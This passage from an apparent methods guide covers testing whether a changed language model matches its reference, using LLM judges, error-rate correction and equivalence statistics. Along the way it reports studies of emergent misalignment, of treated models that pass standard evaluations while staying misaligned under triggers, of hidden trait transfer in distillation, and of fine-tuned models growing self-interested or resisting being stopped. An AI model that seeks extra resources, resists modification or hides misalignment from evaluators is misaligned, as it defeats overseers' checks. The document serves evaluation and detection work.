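Ordinary prompts can also miss a change. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model trained to assume that the user was a woman. Their method found that the model's answers were shorter and worse. It missed the assumption because the model never expressed it, and few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to do so.

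The developer therefore needs prompts chosen to provoke differences, beginning with topics close to the change. For the assistant that has unlearned a book series, these topics include other books in the genre, the films, the actors and the places where the story is set. The results on BOLD suggest adding questions about real people and institutions, even those with no connection to the books. For an edited fact, the developer should ask about everything else involving the same people and places.

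Unrelated topics need testing as well. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, so a handful of unrelated questions may miss it. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers or when researchers change the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The usual test also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

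Developers have tried to prevent the effect by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on good behaviour afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models treated this way can pass standard evaluations but still be as broadly misaligned as untreated models in contexts that trigger the bad behaviour. A developer can test obvious triggers, such as prompts in the format of the fine-tuning examples, but triggers can be hard to predict.

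With distillation, even reading all the training data may not reveal which topics to test. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model could pass on a preference for owls to a student through only sequences of numbers. A developer who inspected those numbers would have had no reason to ask the student about animals. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely related models, which is common when a company distils its own models.

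There is less evidence about long conversations. Pope and colleagues cut answers off at 112 tokens and didn't test multi-turn conversations. But some behaviour, such as giving in when a user keeps objecting, can only appear over several turns. Parikh (2026) found in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* that whether a model holds a position under pressure depends on the model's generation, so a changed model could plausibly differ from its predecessor in this respect.

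Conversations are harder to compare because they diverge after the first answer. The developer can give both models the same transcript and compare only their next answers. This holds the context fixed but misses small differences that build up from turn to turn. Alternatively, a third model can play the user in separate conversations with each model, and the judge can compare the complete transcripts. Some of the differences will then come from the simulated user.

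*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of prompts that covers the main uses and past failures, and running it again whenever the model changes. This makes results comparable over time, but a developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes will eventually fit it to those prompts. Adding some new prompts each round helps prevent this. The developer should also report results for each group of prompts separately, because the overall rate can hide a problem in a small group. For example, if 50 of 1,000 prompts are about named people, and the judge finds differences in 20% of those answers and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 2%.

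### Controls

A model that samples its answers can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer needs to know how often the judge reports a difference when it compares the reference model with itself. This requires sampling two independent answers to each prompt from the reference. Comparing an answer with an exact copy is too easy a test for the judge. In the main experiment by Usami and colleagues, two judges never preferred one of two identical answers in 408 trials, but judges in their earlier experiment often preferred one of two answers that differed only in wording. Pope and colleagues report no comparison of a model with itself.

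Subtracting this baseline isn't quite enough. Suppose the reference gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, while the changed model always gives A. Two answers from the reference differ 48% of the time, but an answer from the reference and one from the changed model differ only 40% of the time. The changed model would seem closer to the reference than the reference is to itself. The solution is to compare the changed model with itself too. Let D be the share of pairs that differ:

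2 × D(reference, changed) − D(reference, reference) − D(changed, changed)

In the example, this is 0.80 − 0.48 − 0 = 0.32. If the judge sorts answers into groups without error, the result on each prompt is zero only when one model gives each kind of answer as often as the other does. A real judge makes errors, and the developer has to measure and correct for them.

The reference must still be available for these comparisons. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an attempt to re-audit four commercial models, three of which were no longer available under the same name or through the same access route. Google had also replaced the model behind one of the names used in the study. A developer should save the reference's weights or, if a provider hosts the models, collect both models' answers at the same time.

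Both models need the same temperature (which sets how random the sampling is), length limit and system prompt, and these should match the settings users will get. A certificate covers only the versions the developer tested. For example, Pope and colleagues stored both models' weights in eight bits to save memory, so strictly speaking, their results apply only to the compressed models.

Sampling several answers per prompt helps reveal behaviour that appears only some of the time. If the changed model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt in 5% of samples, one answer misses it 95% of the time, and 20 answers miss it 36% of the time. But 20 answers to one prompt don't show how the model responds to other prompts, so they can't replace a larger prompt set.

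The judge also needs fixed settings and a fixed version, because its verdicts vary even when nothing else changes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. The pairs were deliberately close, so this rate is probably higher than usual. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reran the same versions of several judges as a baseline before measuring the effect of an upgrade. This prevents a developer from mistaking ordinary noise for the effect of a new judge.

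Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. One of Yagubyan's judges preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Kempf and colleagues swapped the order at random for half the pairs, which stops the bias from favouring either model overall. Dunlap and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. That rule is cautious for proving a difference but wrong for certifying equivalence, because it counts inconsistent verdicts as evidence that the models match. The developer should count such pairs as different, or have a person read them.

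Finally, the judge shouldn't be told which model wrote which answer, or which result the developer hopes for. Removing the models' names is easy, but the answers may still reveal which model wrote them. For example, a distilled model may show its reasoning or describe itself as an AI more often than the original does. The developer can remove the reasoning if users won't see it, but must keep any difference that users will see, even if it identifies the model, because that difference is part of the behaviour being compared.

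## How to measure the judge's errors

Suppose the judge labels 80 of the developer's 1,000 pairs of answers "different". Some of the 80 may be false alarms, and some of the other 920 pairs may contain differences the judge missed. To estimate how many pairs really differ, the developer needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of real differences it recognises) and specificity (the share of real matches it recognises). Instead of these rates, validation studies usually report how often the judge agrees with people or with other judges.

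### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 pairs differ. A program that always answers "same" would agree with a careful human reader on 960 pairs, or 96%. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would find 32 of the 40 differences and recognise 912 of the 960 matches, so it would agree with the reader on 944 pairs, or 94.4%. The program scores higher even though it finds none of the differences, because so few pairs differ.

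Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The program that always answers "same" has a kappa of 0, and the judge has a kappa of about 0.51. With the same two error rates, the judge would have a kappa of 0.75 on a set in which half the pairs differ. A kappa from a balanced validation set therefore doesn't apply to a sample in which few pairs differ.

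*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents delete facts from their stored memory when a user asks them to. A language-model judge graded the agents' answers, and one person regraded 100 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two agreed on 98 answers, for a kappa of 0.96. The person rejected one of the 54 answers that the judge had marked correct and accepted one of the 46 that it had marked incorrect.

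These figures are excellent, but Xie and colleagues chose the answers so that both verdicts would be well represented. Such a sample shows how often each verdict is right, but it doesn't directly show what share of the real errors the judge finds, which can be very different. Suppose the developer checks 50 pairs that the judge called "different" and 50 that it called "same", and finds one mistake in each group. Agreement is again 98%. But 2% of the 920 "same" pairs is about 18 missed differences, while 98% of the 80 "different" pairs is about 78 real ones. The judge's sensitivity is then 78 out of 96, or 81%. Even that is uncertain, because one mistake in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of more than 10%, which would mean the judge missed more differences than it found.

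### Grading against a known answer

Several recent unlearning papers have validated their judges, and most report good results. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human judgments on 360 queries. Given the question and the true answer, the judge separated correct from incorrect model answers almost perfectly. ROUGE-L, an older score that counts the words two texts share in the same order, did poorly because it doesn't detect paraphrases.

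*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) used a judge to label answers about facts a model was supposed to have forgotten as leaks, fabrications, gibberish or refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, which were both given the relevant fact, chose the same label for 94 of 100 answers (kappa = 0.907).

In all three tests, the judge graded one answer against a known truth. In the test by Xie and colleagues, for example, one forgotten fact was that a user had studied applied mathematics, so the judge only had to check whether the answer revealed it. The developer's judge has to compare two answers without a known truth to check them against. Two long answers about a medicine might differ in the dose, a warning, a date or the final recommendation, and the judge has to notice whichever one changed without being told where to look. Good results on the easier task are encouraging, but they don't establish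 the judge's error rates on the harder one.

Judges agree less when their instructions leave room for interpretation. In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) had three language models score the answers of unlearned models on six qualities. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.86 and 0.91 for the three qualities concerning knowledge the model should have kept, but only 0.45 for "deviation quality", which rewards an answer for departing from the forgotten one. Some judges scored meaningless repetition high because it revealed nothing, while others scored it low because it wasn't a proper answer. A stronger judge wouldn't solve this, because the instructions didn't specify how to score such answers.

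Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, avoided that ambiguity by instructing GPT-4o to give gibberish the lowest score. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't change their conclusions much. But when they used GPT-4o to judge whether a model still answered other questions correctly, they didn't provide the correct answers, so the judgments depended on what GPT-4o had learned in training.

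### Biases and shared mistakes

A bias matters to a certificate if it changes the judge's sensitivity or specificity on the pairs being compared. Yagubyan found that one small judge usually preferred whichever answer came first. In a much larger 2025 study, Lin Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Judges are most prone to it when the answers are close in quality, as they mostly are in an equivalence check. Position may matter less when a judge only has to say "same" or "different", because it isn't choosing a winner.

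Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model may have written the better answer. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with verifiable answers. Judges sometimes favoured their own answers even when those answers were wrong, but reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this effect. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A teacher model is therefore a poor judge of a model distilled from it, because the student is likely to have learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

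Differences in style mainly risk lowering the judge's specificity. If fine-tuning makes a model wordier, a judge that reacts to length will report differences even where the content is the same. When answers are nearly identical, the judge may miss real differences, which lowers its sensitivity, as happened with equivalence classifiers reading code.

Adding a second judge helps less when the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 20% of real differences, and the developer counts a pair as different if either judge reports it. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 4% of the differences. If each judge misses half of the differences that the other misses, they will both miss 10%. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and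 more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that judges are right when they agree.

The same problem can affect validation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked a judge on 60 replies and found that it agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. But the two reviewers were an AI assistant, which labelled all 60 replies, and Kaplan, who labelled only 20. If language models tend to misread the same replies, this check would miss some of the judge's mistakes.

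### Correcting the observed rate

Once the developer knows the two error rates, correcting the judge's total is simple. The judge reports a pair as different either because it detects a real difference or because it raises a false alarm:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

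Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the judge called 80 of 1,000 pairs different, so the observed rate is 0.08. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

true rate = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%

The corrected rate is half the observed rate because a judge with this specificity would raise about 48 false alarms among 960 matching pairs. The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 0.92, the estimated true rate is 0%, because false alarms alone would account for all 80 reports. If it is 0.97, the estimate is about 6.5%. A negative estimate would mean that the judge reported fewer differences than false alarms alone should produce at the assumed specificity, either by chance or because that specificity is wrong.

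Sensitivity has a smaller effect than specificity here. The true rate would be 4.6% at a sensitivity of 0.70 and 3.5% at 0.90. A small error in specificity matters more because it changes the number of false alarms among hundreds of matches, while a small error in sensitivity affects only the count of a few real differences.

### How many pairs people need to label

The developer can estimate specificity by having people identify pairs of answers that really match and counting how many the judge calls different. With n matching pairs, the 95% margin of error is about:

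1.96 × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ n)

The developer needs about 460 matching pairs to measure a specificity of 0.95 to within 0.02, which is barely precise enough to distinguish it from 0.92 or 0.97. In the example, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimated true rate by about 1.3 points, so keeping the resulting error below one point takes about 3,000 matching pairs.

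The sample of 1,000 prompts adds its own uncertainty. Let q be the observed rate, r the corrected rate, N the number of pairs the judge read, and d and m the numbers of differing and matching pairs that people labelled. If the samples are independent, the variance of r is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/N + r² × sens(1 − sens)/d + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/m] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)²

The 95% interval is r plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table assumes that people also labelled 200 differing pairs.

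| Matching pairs labelled | Margin for specificity | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±3.0 points | 0% to 8.5% |
| 500 | ±1.9 points | 0.7% to 7.3% |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 1.2% to 6.8% |
| 3,000 | ±0.8 points | 1.5% to 6.5% |
| Specificity known exactly | 0 | 1.7% to 6.3% |

Adding labels soon stops helping, because the number of false alarms varies even when the false alarm rate is known exactly. Many evaluations leave out the uncertainty that comes from the judge. According to Kaplan, Messing found in 2026 that standard errors from typical pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. In 2025, Chungpa Lee and colleagues proposed intervals that combine the correction formula with the uncertainty in both error rates. In 2026, Feng and colleagues showed how to calibrate an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

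The developer can often do better by having people label some of the 1,000 pairs instead of a separate calibration set. Suppose people read all 80 pairs that the judge called different and find that 32 really differ. They then read a random half of the other 920 pairs and find four differences, which suggests about eight in the whole group. The estimate is again 40 in 1,000, or 4%, but the 95% interval is now roughly 2.7% to 5.3%. These 540 labels give a narrower interval than 3,000 matching pairs did, because people have counted the false alarms instead of estimating their number. The estimate also no longer depends on whether calibration pairs resemble the real ones, though it still depends on people labelling the pairs correctly.

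There is a limit to how much human labelling a judge can save. A method called prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over all pairs and adjusts it by the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on a random subset. In its most efficient form, with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of labels saved is the square of the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For the judge in the example, that is:

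0.75² × (0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.29

So the judge can replace at most 29% of the human labels on randomly chosen pairs, even though it is right on more than 94% of pairs. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which pairs to label, as above, saves somewhat more labels. The 540 labels chosen this way are about as informative as 830 chosen at random.

In a 2025 paper, Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt studied judges that grade whether another model's answers are correct. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was smaller. The theorem doesn't directly apply to a judge that only compares two answers, because a model can detect that one answer gives 5 mg and the other 50 mg without knowing which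 is right. But in the example too, a fairly accurate judge saves only a modest share of the labels, because differences are so rare.

### Building the calibration set

A separate calibration set is still useful, because a random sample of real pairs may contain too few differences to show which kinds the judge misses. The four missed differences in the example are enough to estimate a rate, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the judge tends to overlook missing warnings.

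For the matching pairs, the developer can reuse the pairs of answers sampled from the reference model, after people remove any pairs whose answers differ in content. Some of the matching pairs should also imitate the changed model's style, for example with longer answers or more lists. Otherwise, the developer will measure specificity on answers that are more alike than the ones the judge will read.

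To make the differing pairs, the developer can plant changes of different sizes. In a medical answer, the largest might reverse the recommendation, a smaller one might change one of several doses, and the smallest might drop a warning from the last paragraph. Each change should appear in two versions of the answer, one otherwise copied exactly and one reworded throughout. A language model can write most of these pairs, but people should check them. The developer should also add real differences that people found in pairs the judge had labeled "same", because the differences one language model plants may be the ones another easily detects.

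The developer should then report sensitivity separately for each kind of change. Suppose the judge detects 95% of reversed recommendations but only 40% of missing warnings. If all the real differences are missing warnings, the corrected rate in the example is 0.03 ÷ 0.35, or 8.6%, more than twice the earlier estimate. The average sensitivity on the calibration set depends on how many changes of each kind the developer planted, so it applies to real differences only if they occur in the same proportions. When the proportions are unknown, using the lowest sensitivity for any plausible kind of change gives the most cautious estimate.

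The labelled pairs should come from as many different prompts as possible. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that similarity among the answers to these paraphrases increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold. With a threefold increase, 460 pairs could carry only as much information as about 150 independent ones. The developer should also write the judge's instructions using one part of the calibration set and measure the judge's errors on another, because instructions tuned on particular pairs will work better on those pairs than on new ones.

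Another test is to change the model itself by graded amounts. Kaplan trained several copies of the same model on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a larger share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones in each successive copy. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful share varied. A developer could similarly train copies on a small number of wrong facts to find out how much damage the whole procedure can detect.

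### Whether a judge's biases cancel

This labelling would matter less if the judge's mistakes cancelled out. Kaplan argues that they largely do when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. If the judge has the same blind spots and biases both times, "they cancel in the comparison", unless the change falls entirely within the blind spots. On this view, the judge doesn't need to be as capable as the model it rates.

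The formula for the observed rate shows when this is right. Suppose a judge rates single answers as acceptable or harmful, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The false alarms then contribute equally to both observed rates, and subtracting one from the other gives:

observed change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A constant bias cancels when the two versions are compared, but the measured change is smaller than the real one. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it is only three quarters as large. This relationship holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

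| What happens after the change | True harmful rate | Observed harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates stay the same | 4% to 12% | 8% to 14% |
| The judge detects 5% of the new harmful answers | 4% to 12% | 8% to 8% |
| The judge detects none of the new harmful answers | 4% to 12% | 8% to 7.6% |
| Specificity falls from 95% to 90% | 4% to 4% | 8% to 12.8% |

In the second row, the harmful rate triples but the rate measured by the judge stays the same, even though the judge catches a few of the new harmful answers. Kaplan's exception is therefore too narrow, because a change that falls mostly within a blind spot can be hidden too. The judge detects each kind of harmful answer as well as it did before, but its average sensitivity falls because more of the harmful answers are now of the kind it detects poorly. In the last row, the changed model is no more harmful than before, but something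 about its answers, such as a new style, triggers more false alarms.

Kaplan tested some of these possibilities on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. One set of 180 prompts, made from 30 questions, tested self-interest (whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed). A second set tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and a third contained 35 harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B classified the replies. The reference was a copy trained only on correct medical advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

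Every model answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared each model's two sets of answers as a null test. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Kaplan cites this as direct evidence that the judge's errors cancel, but any judge whose errors depend only on the answers it reads would give the same result. Even a judge that called every reply acceptable would find no difference between two samples from one model. The null test shows that the procedure doesn't report false changes, but the trained copies are a better test of whether it detects real ones.

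| Share of harmful training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning (points) | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen without reasoning (points) | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, without reasoning | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
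| The same, corrected for the judge's sensitivity | 0% | 10% | 32% | 55% | 66% | 70% |

The first two rows show the change in the share of replies that the judge rated acceptable, so a negative number means the model became more self-interested. Without reasoning, the score fell steadily as the harmful share grew. The judge could clearly detect this kind of change, and a second judge that graded replies from 1 to 7 found the same large effects. Llama's self-interest score also fell, by 31 points at the highest harmful share.

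The medical questions show how much a judge's errors can shrink a measured difference between models. When Kaplan tested the judge on known answers to 200 of these questions, it called every correct answer safe but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is therefore about 0.77. Dividing by this raises the harmful rate at the highest share from 54% to about 70%, assuming that the trained models' harmful answers were as easy to recognise as the known ones. The error did not cancel when the models were compared, because the reference model gave hardly any harmful answers for the judge to miss.

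Smaller changes were less reliable. The classifier assigned every reply to one of its categories, even if the model had misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded replies in which the model had misunderstood the question, the main results remained, but three marginal ones were no longer distinguishable from zero. One was an apparent 5-point improvement in Qwen, without reasoning, after training on correct advice. The 1-to-7 judge had shown a slight decline for the same comparison. One would expect this if a judge's errors don't cancel exactly. It matters more to a developer trying to rule out a difference of two or three points than to Kaplan, whose main effects were ten times as large.

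Kaplan also concludes that asking more questions improves precision more than a better judge would, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. But Kaplan measured the judge's share by having it score the same replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. This method measures only inconsistency, so a judge that made the same mistake every time would add nothing to its measured share. Asking more questions would then make the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

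When Qwen reasoned before answering, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice scored within 3 points of the reference on self-interest, but with reasoning turned off it scored 30 points lower. Measurements of its internal activity had also moved about 70% of the way towards those of the copy trained only on harmful advice. Even a perfect judge would have passed this copy if the developer had tested it only with reasoning turned on. A certificate therefore has to state whether reasoning was on, and it should cover both settings if users can switch between them.

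Some of the judge's errors can still cancel when the developer compares pairs of answers. The earlier formula for models that sample their answers doubles the share of differing pairs between the two models and subtracts the share within each model. If the judge has the same error rates in all three comparisons, its false alarms cancel, and the formula gives the true result multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the earlier example with a true result of 0.32, this judge would give 0.24, and dividing by 0.75 recovers 0.32. But two answers from one model usually resemble each other more than answers from different models do, so the judge may well raise fewer false alarms on them. The developer should therefore have people label some pairs from each of the three comparisons and correct each rate separately.

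## How many prompts a claim of equivalence needs

Even with a perfect judge, a developer tests only a sample of prompts, and two models that differ can look alike on a small sample. Suppose the developer grades both models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts as acceptable or unacceptable. Only the reference model's answer is acceptable on 63 prompts, only the changed model's is acceptable on 57, and the grades match on the other 880. The changed model's share of acceptable answers is 0.6 percentage points lower.

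The difference here is not statistically significant, because two equally good models would often score this far apart. But if the changed model were 2 points worse, it would still do at least this well about one time in ten. The test is also easier to "pass" with fewer prompts, since ten would reveal almost nothing. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show equivalence, as Shieh (2016) stresses in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*.

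### Testing against a margin

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence. Medical researchers use it to show that two formulations of a drug are equivalent. The developer declares a margin m before collecting any data, and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- The changed model is worse than the reference by m or more.
- The changed model is better than the reference by m or more.

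If D is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the data reject both at the 5% level when:

(D + m) ÷ SE > 1.645 and (D − m) ÷ SE < −1.645

In the example, D is −0.6 points and SE is about 1.1. With a margin of 2 points, the second ratio is −2.4, which rules out an improvement of 2 points. The first is only 1.3, which does not rule out a drop of 2 points, so the changed model fails the equivalence test.

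Another way to run the same test is to check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −2.4 to +1.2. With 5,000 prompts and the same proportions, it would run from −1.4 to +0.2, and the model would pass. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error. The chance of a false acceptance is still at most about 5%, because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin.

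A model can be measurably worse than its reference and still pass an equivalence test. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that did part of its calculation in eight-bit numbers. Accuracy on 25,282 benchmark questions fell by 0.79 points, a drop that chance alone would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. The 90% interval for the drop is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the eight-bit version passes with a margin of 2 points but not 1.

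### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that matters, and deciding what matters isn't a statistical question. *baymedr*, which describes software for medical trials, leaves that decision to experts in the field or to regulators. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which patients with back pain start to report feeling "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres.

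AI researchers have justified their margins in other ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the typical disagreement between human annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

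These are reasons to think a difference is small, but not that it is harmless. Even if annotators disagree by 3 points about a single translation, an average drop of 3 points still affects many readers. If the developer's assistant answers a million prompts a day, a margin of 2 points allows up to 20,000 more unacceptable answers daily. That may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for medical advice.

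The developer has to declare the margin in advance because a small change to it can reverse the verdict. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten were at 0.03. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found two models equivalent within 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so a margin of 0.2 would not have shown equivalence.

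### From discordance to sample size

The number of prompts depends mainly on discordance, the share of items that one model gets right and the other wrong. On each prompt, the difference between the two grades is −1, 0 or 1. If the models are equally accurate overall, the variance of this difference is simply the share of prompts on which it isn't zero, which is the discordance. Singh uses this to calculate how many items a test needs:

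n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √discordance ÷ margin)²

The 1.645 limits false acceptances to 5%, and the 0.842 is meant to give truly equivalent models an 80% chance of passing. With a discordance of 0.12 and a margin of 2 points (0.02), the formula gives 1,855 items. Halving the margin quadruples that number to 7,420.

The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, but in that case 1,855 items give only about a 60% chance of passing. A value of 0.842 leaves a 20% chance that the observed difference will be too far from zero in one direction, but it can be too far in either direction when the true difference is zero, so the chance of failing is 40%. Shieh's method uses 1.282 in this case, which leaves a 10% chance on each side. This raises the requirement to 2,570 items and multiplies every count from the original formula by about 1.39.

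The test needs even more items if the true difference isn't zero. A changed model that is 1 point worse is only 1 point inside a 2-point margin, so the test needs about 7,400 items to give it an 80% chance of passing. Here 0.842 is the right value, because nearly all the risk of failing is on one side.

These numbers depend on the developer giving both models the same items and comparing the grades item by item. If the developer treated the two sets of grades as unrelated samples, the original formula would require 7,722 items instead of 1,855. The table applies both versions, with a margin of 2 points, to typical discordances that Singh measured for compressed models on three benchmarks.

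| Benchmark | Typical discordance | Items, using 0.842 | Items, using 1.282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.048 | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.077 | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.140 | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

GPQA is the hardest of these benchmarks but needs the fewest items, because compression changed fewer of its grades. So a developer can't guess the required sample size from how hard the prompts seem.

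Discordance isn't zero even when the model hasn't changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice, always choosing the most probable token, rounding errors changed 1.3% of the grades. Using different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. Random sampling has a much larger effect. At a fairly low temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the grades on one benchmark changed from run to run. With that much discordance, even comparing a model with itself requires about 4,300 items for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise.

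Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions whose grades are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its grade never varied. The remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 grades that changed in a version with four-bit weights. This works for detecting general damage but is risky for certifying an edited model. An edit can replace an answer that the reference always gets right, and the trimmed set would leave out those questions. The developer would also have to rescale the margin, because the same number of changed grades is a larger share of a smaller set.

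### What the record of compressed models shows

Singh's 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals show that a small difference in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. The median discordance was 12%, about five times the median accuracy difference of 2.2 points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Even in the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the median discordance was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

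Newer compression methods disturb models less, but the difference in accuracy understates the disturbance just as much. Discordance was 13.7% for models that volunteers compressed in 2023 and 4.8% for a company's more recent releases, but in both groups it was about 5.2 times the difference in accuracy.

Most of these evaluations were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. At a margin of 2 points, 121 of the 1,707 comparisons passed the equivalence test, 390 showed a significant difference, and 11 of these did both. The remaining 1,207 (71%) did neither, and anyone who treated "no significant difference" as equivalence would have accepted all of them.

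None of the 16 published claims in Singh's audit had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result rather than a tolerance. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the relevant tasks, so outsiders can't run the paired test.

The size of the evaluations was a smaller problem than these omissions. Five claims gave too little information to assess or used a measure that doesn't grade answers right or wrong. Of the other 11, ten had enough items for a 2-point margin. The exception came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a method for storing weights in about four bits. It used 1,838 items, but Singh's formula requires 2,010. Singh treats this as borderline, because the paper would pass if its discordance were slightly lower than assumed. With the corrected value of 1.282, the paper would need about 1,890 items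 even at the low end of Singh's discordance range, so it falls short. The other ten still have enough at typical discordances.

Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ, another method that uses a small sample of ordinary text to decide how to store the weights. Singh applied both methods to four models with five random draws of this text, gave both the same draw each time, and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the draw.

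For one seven-billion-parameter model, GPTQ's and AWQ's average scores on school mathematics were 0.58 points apart, but 17.7% of the items changed between right and wrong. The gap ranged from 2.2 points in GPTQ's favour to 2.3 points in AWQ's. With only 1,000 mathematics questions, some of this variation is sampling noise. On the other benchmark, with 14,042 questions, the draw affected accuracy more than the choice of questions did. More test questions can't remove the variation caused by the draw, because each draw produces a different model. A developer who repeats the procedure with a new random seed therefore has to test the new model.

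The grading method can affect a score more than the compression does. Singh scored 1,000 answers from a small, uncompressed model with a strict filter that required the final number in a fixed format. Accuracy was 0.232, partly because the filter rejected answers such as "$18" for the dollar sign. A more flexible filter gave 0.566 on the same answers. Using one filter for both models doesn't fully solve this problem, because an edit that only made the model add dollar signs more often would look like a large loss of mathematical ability under the strict filter.

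### What carries over to editing

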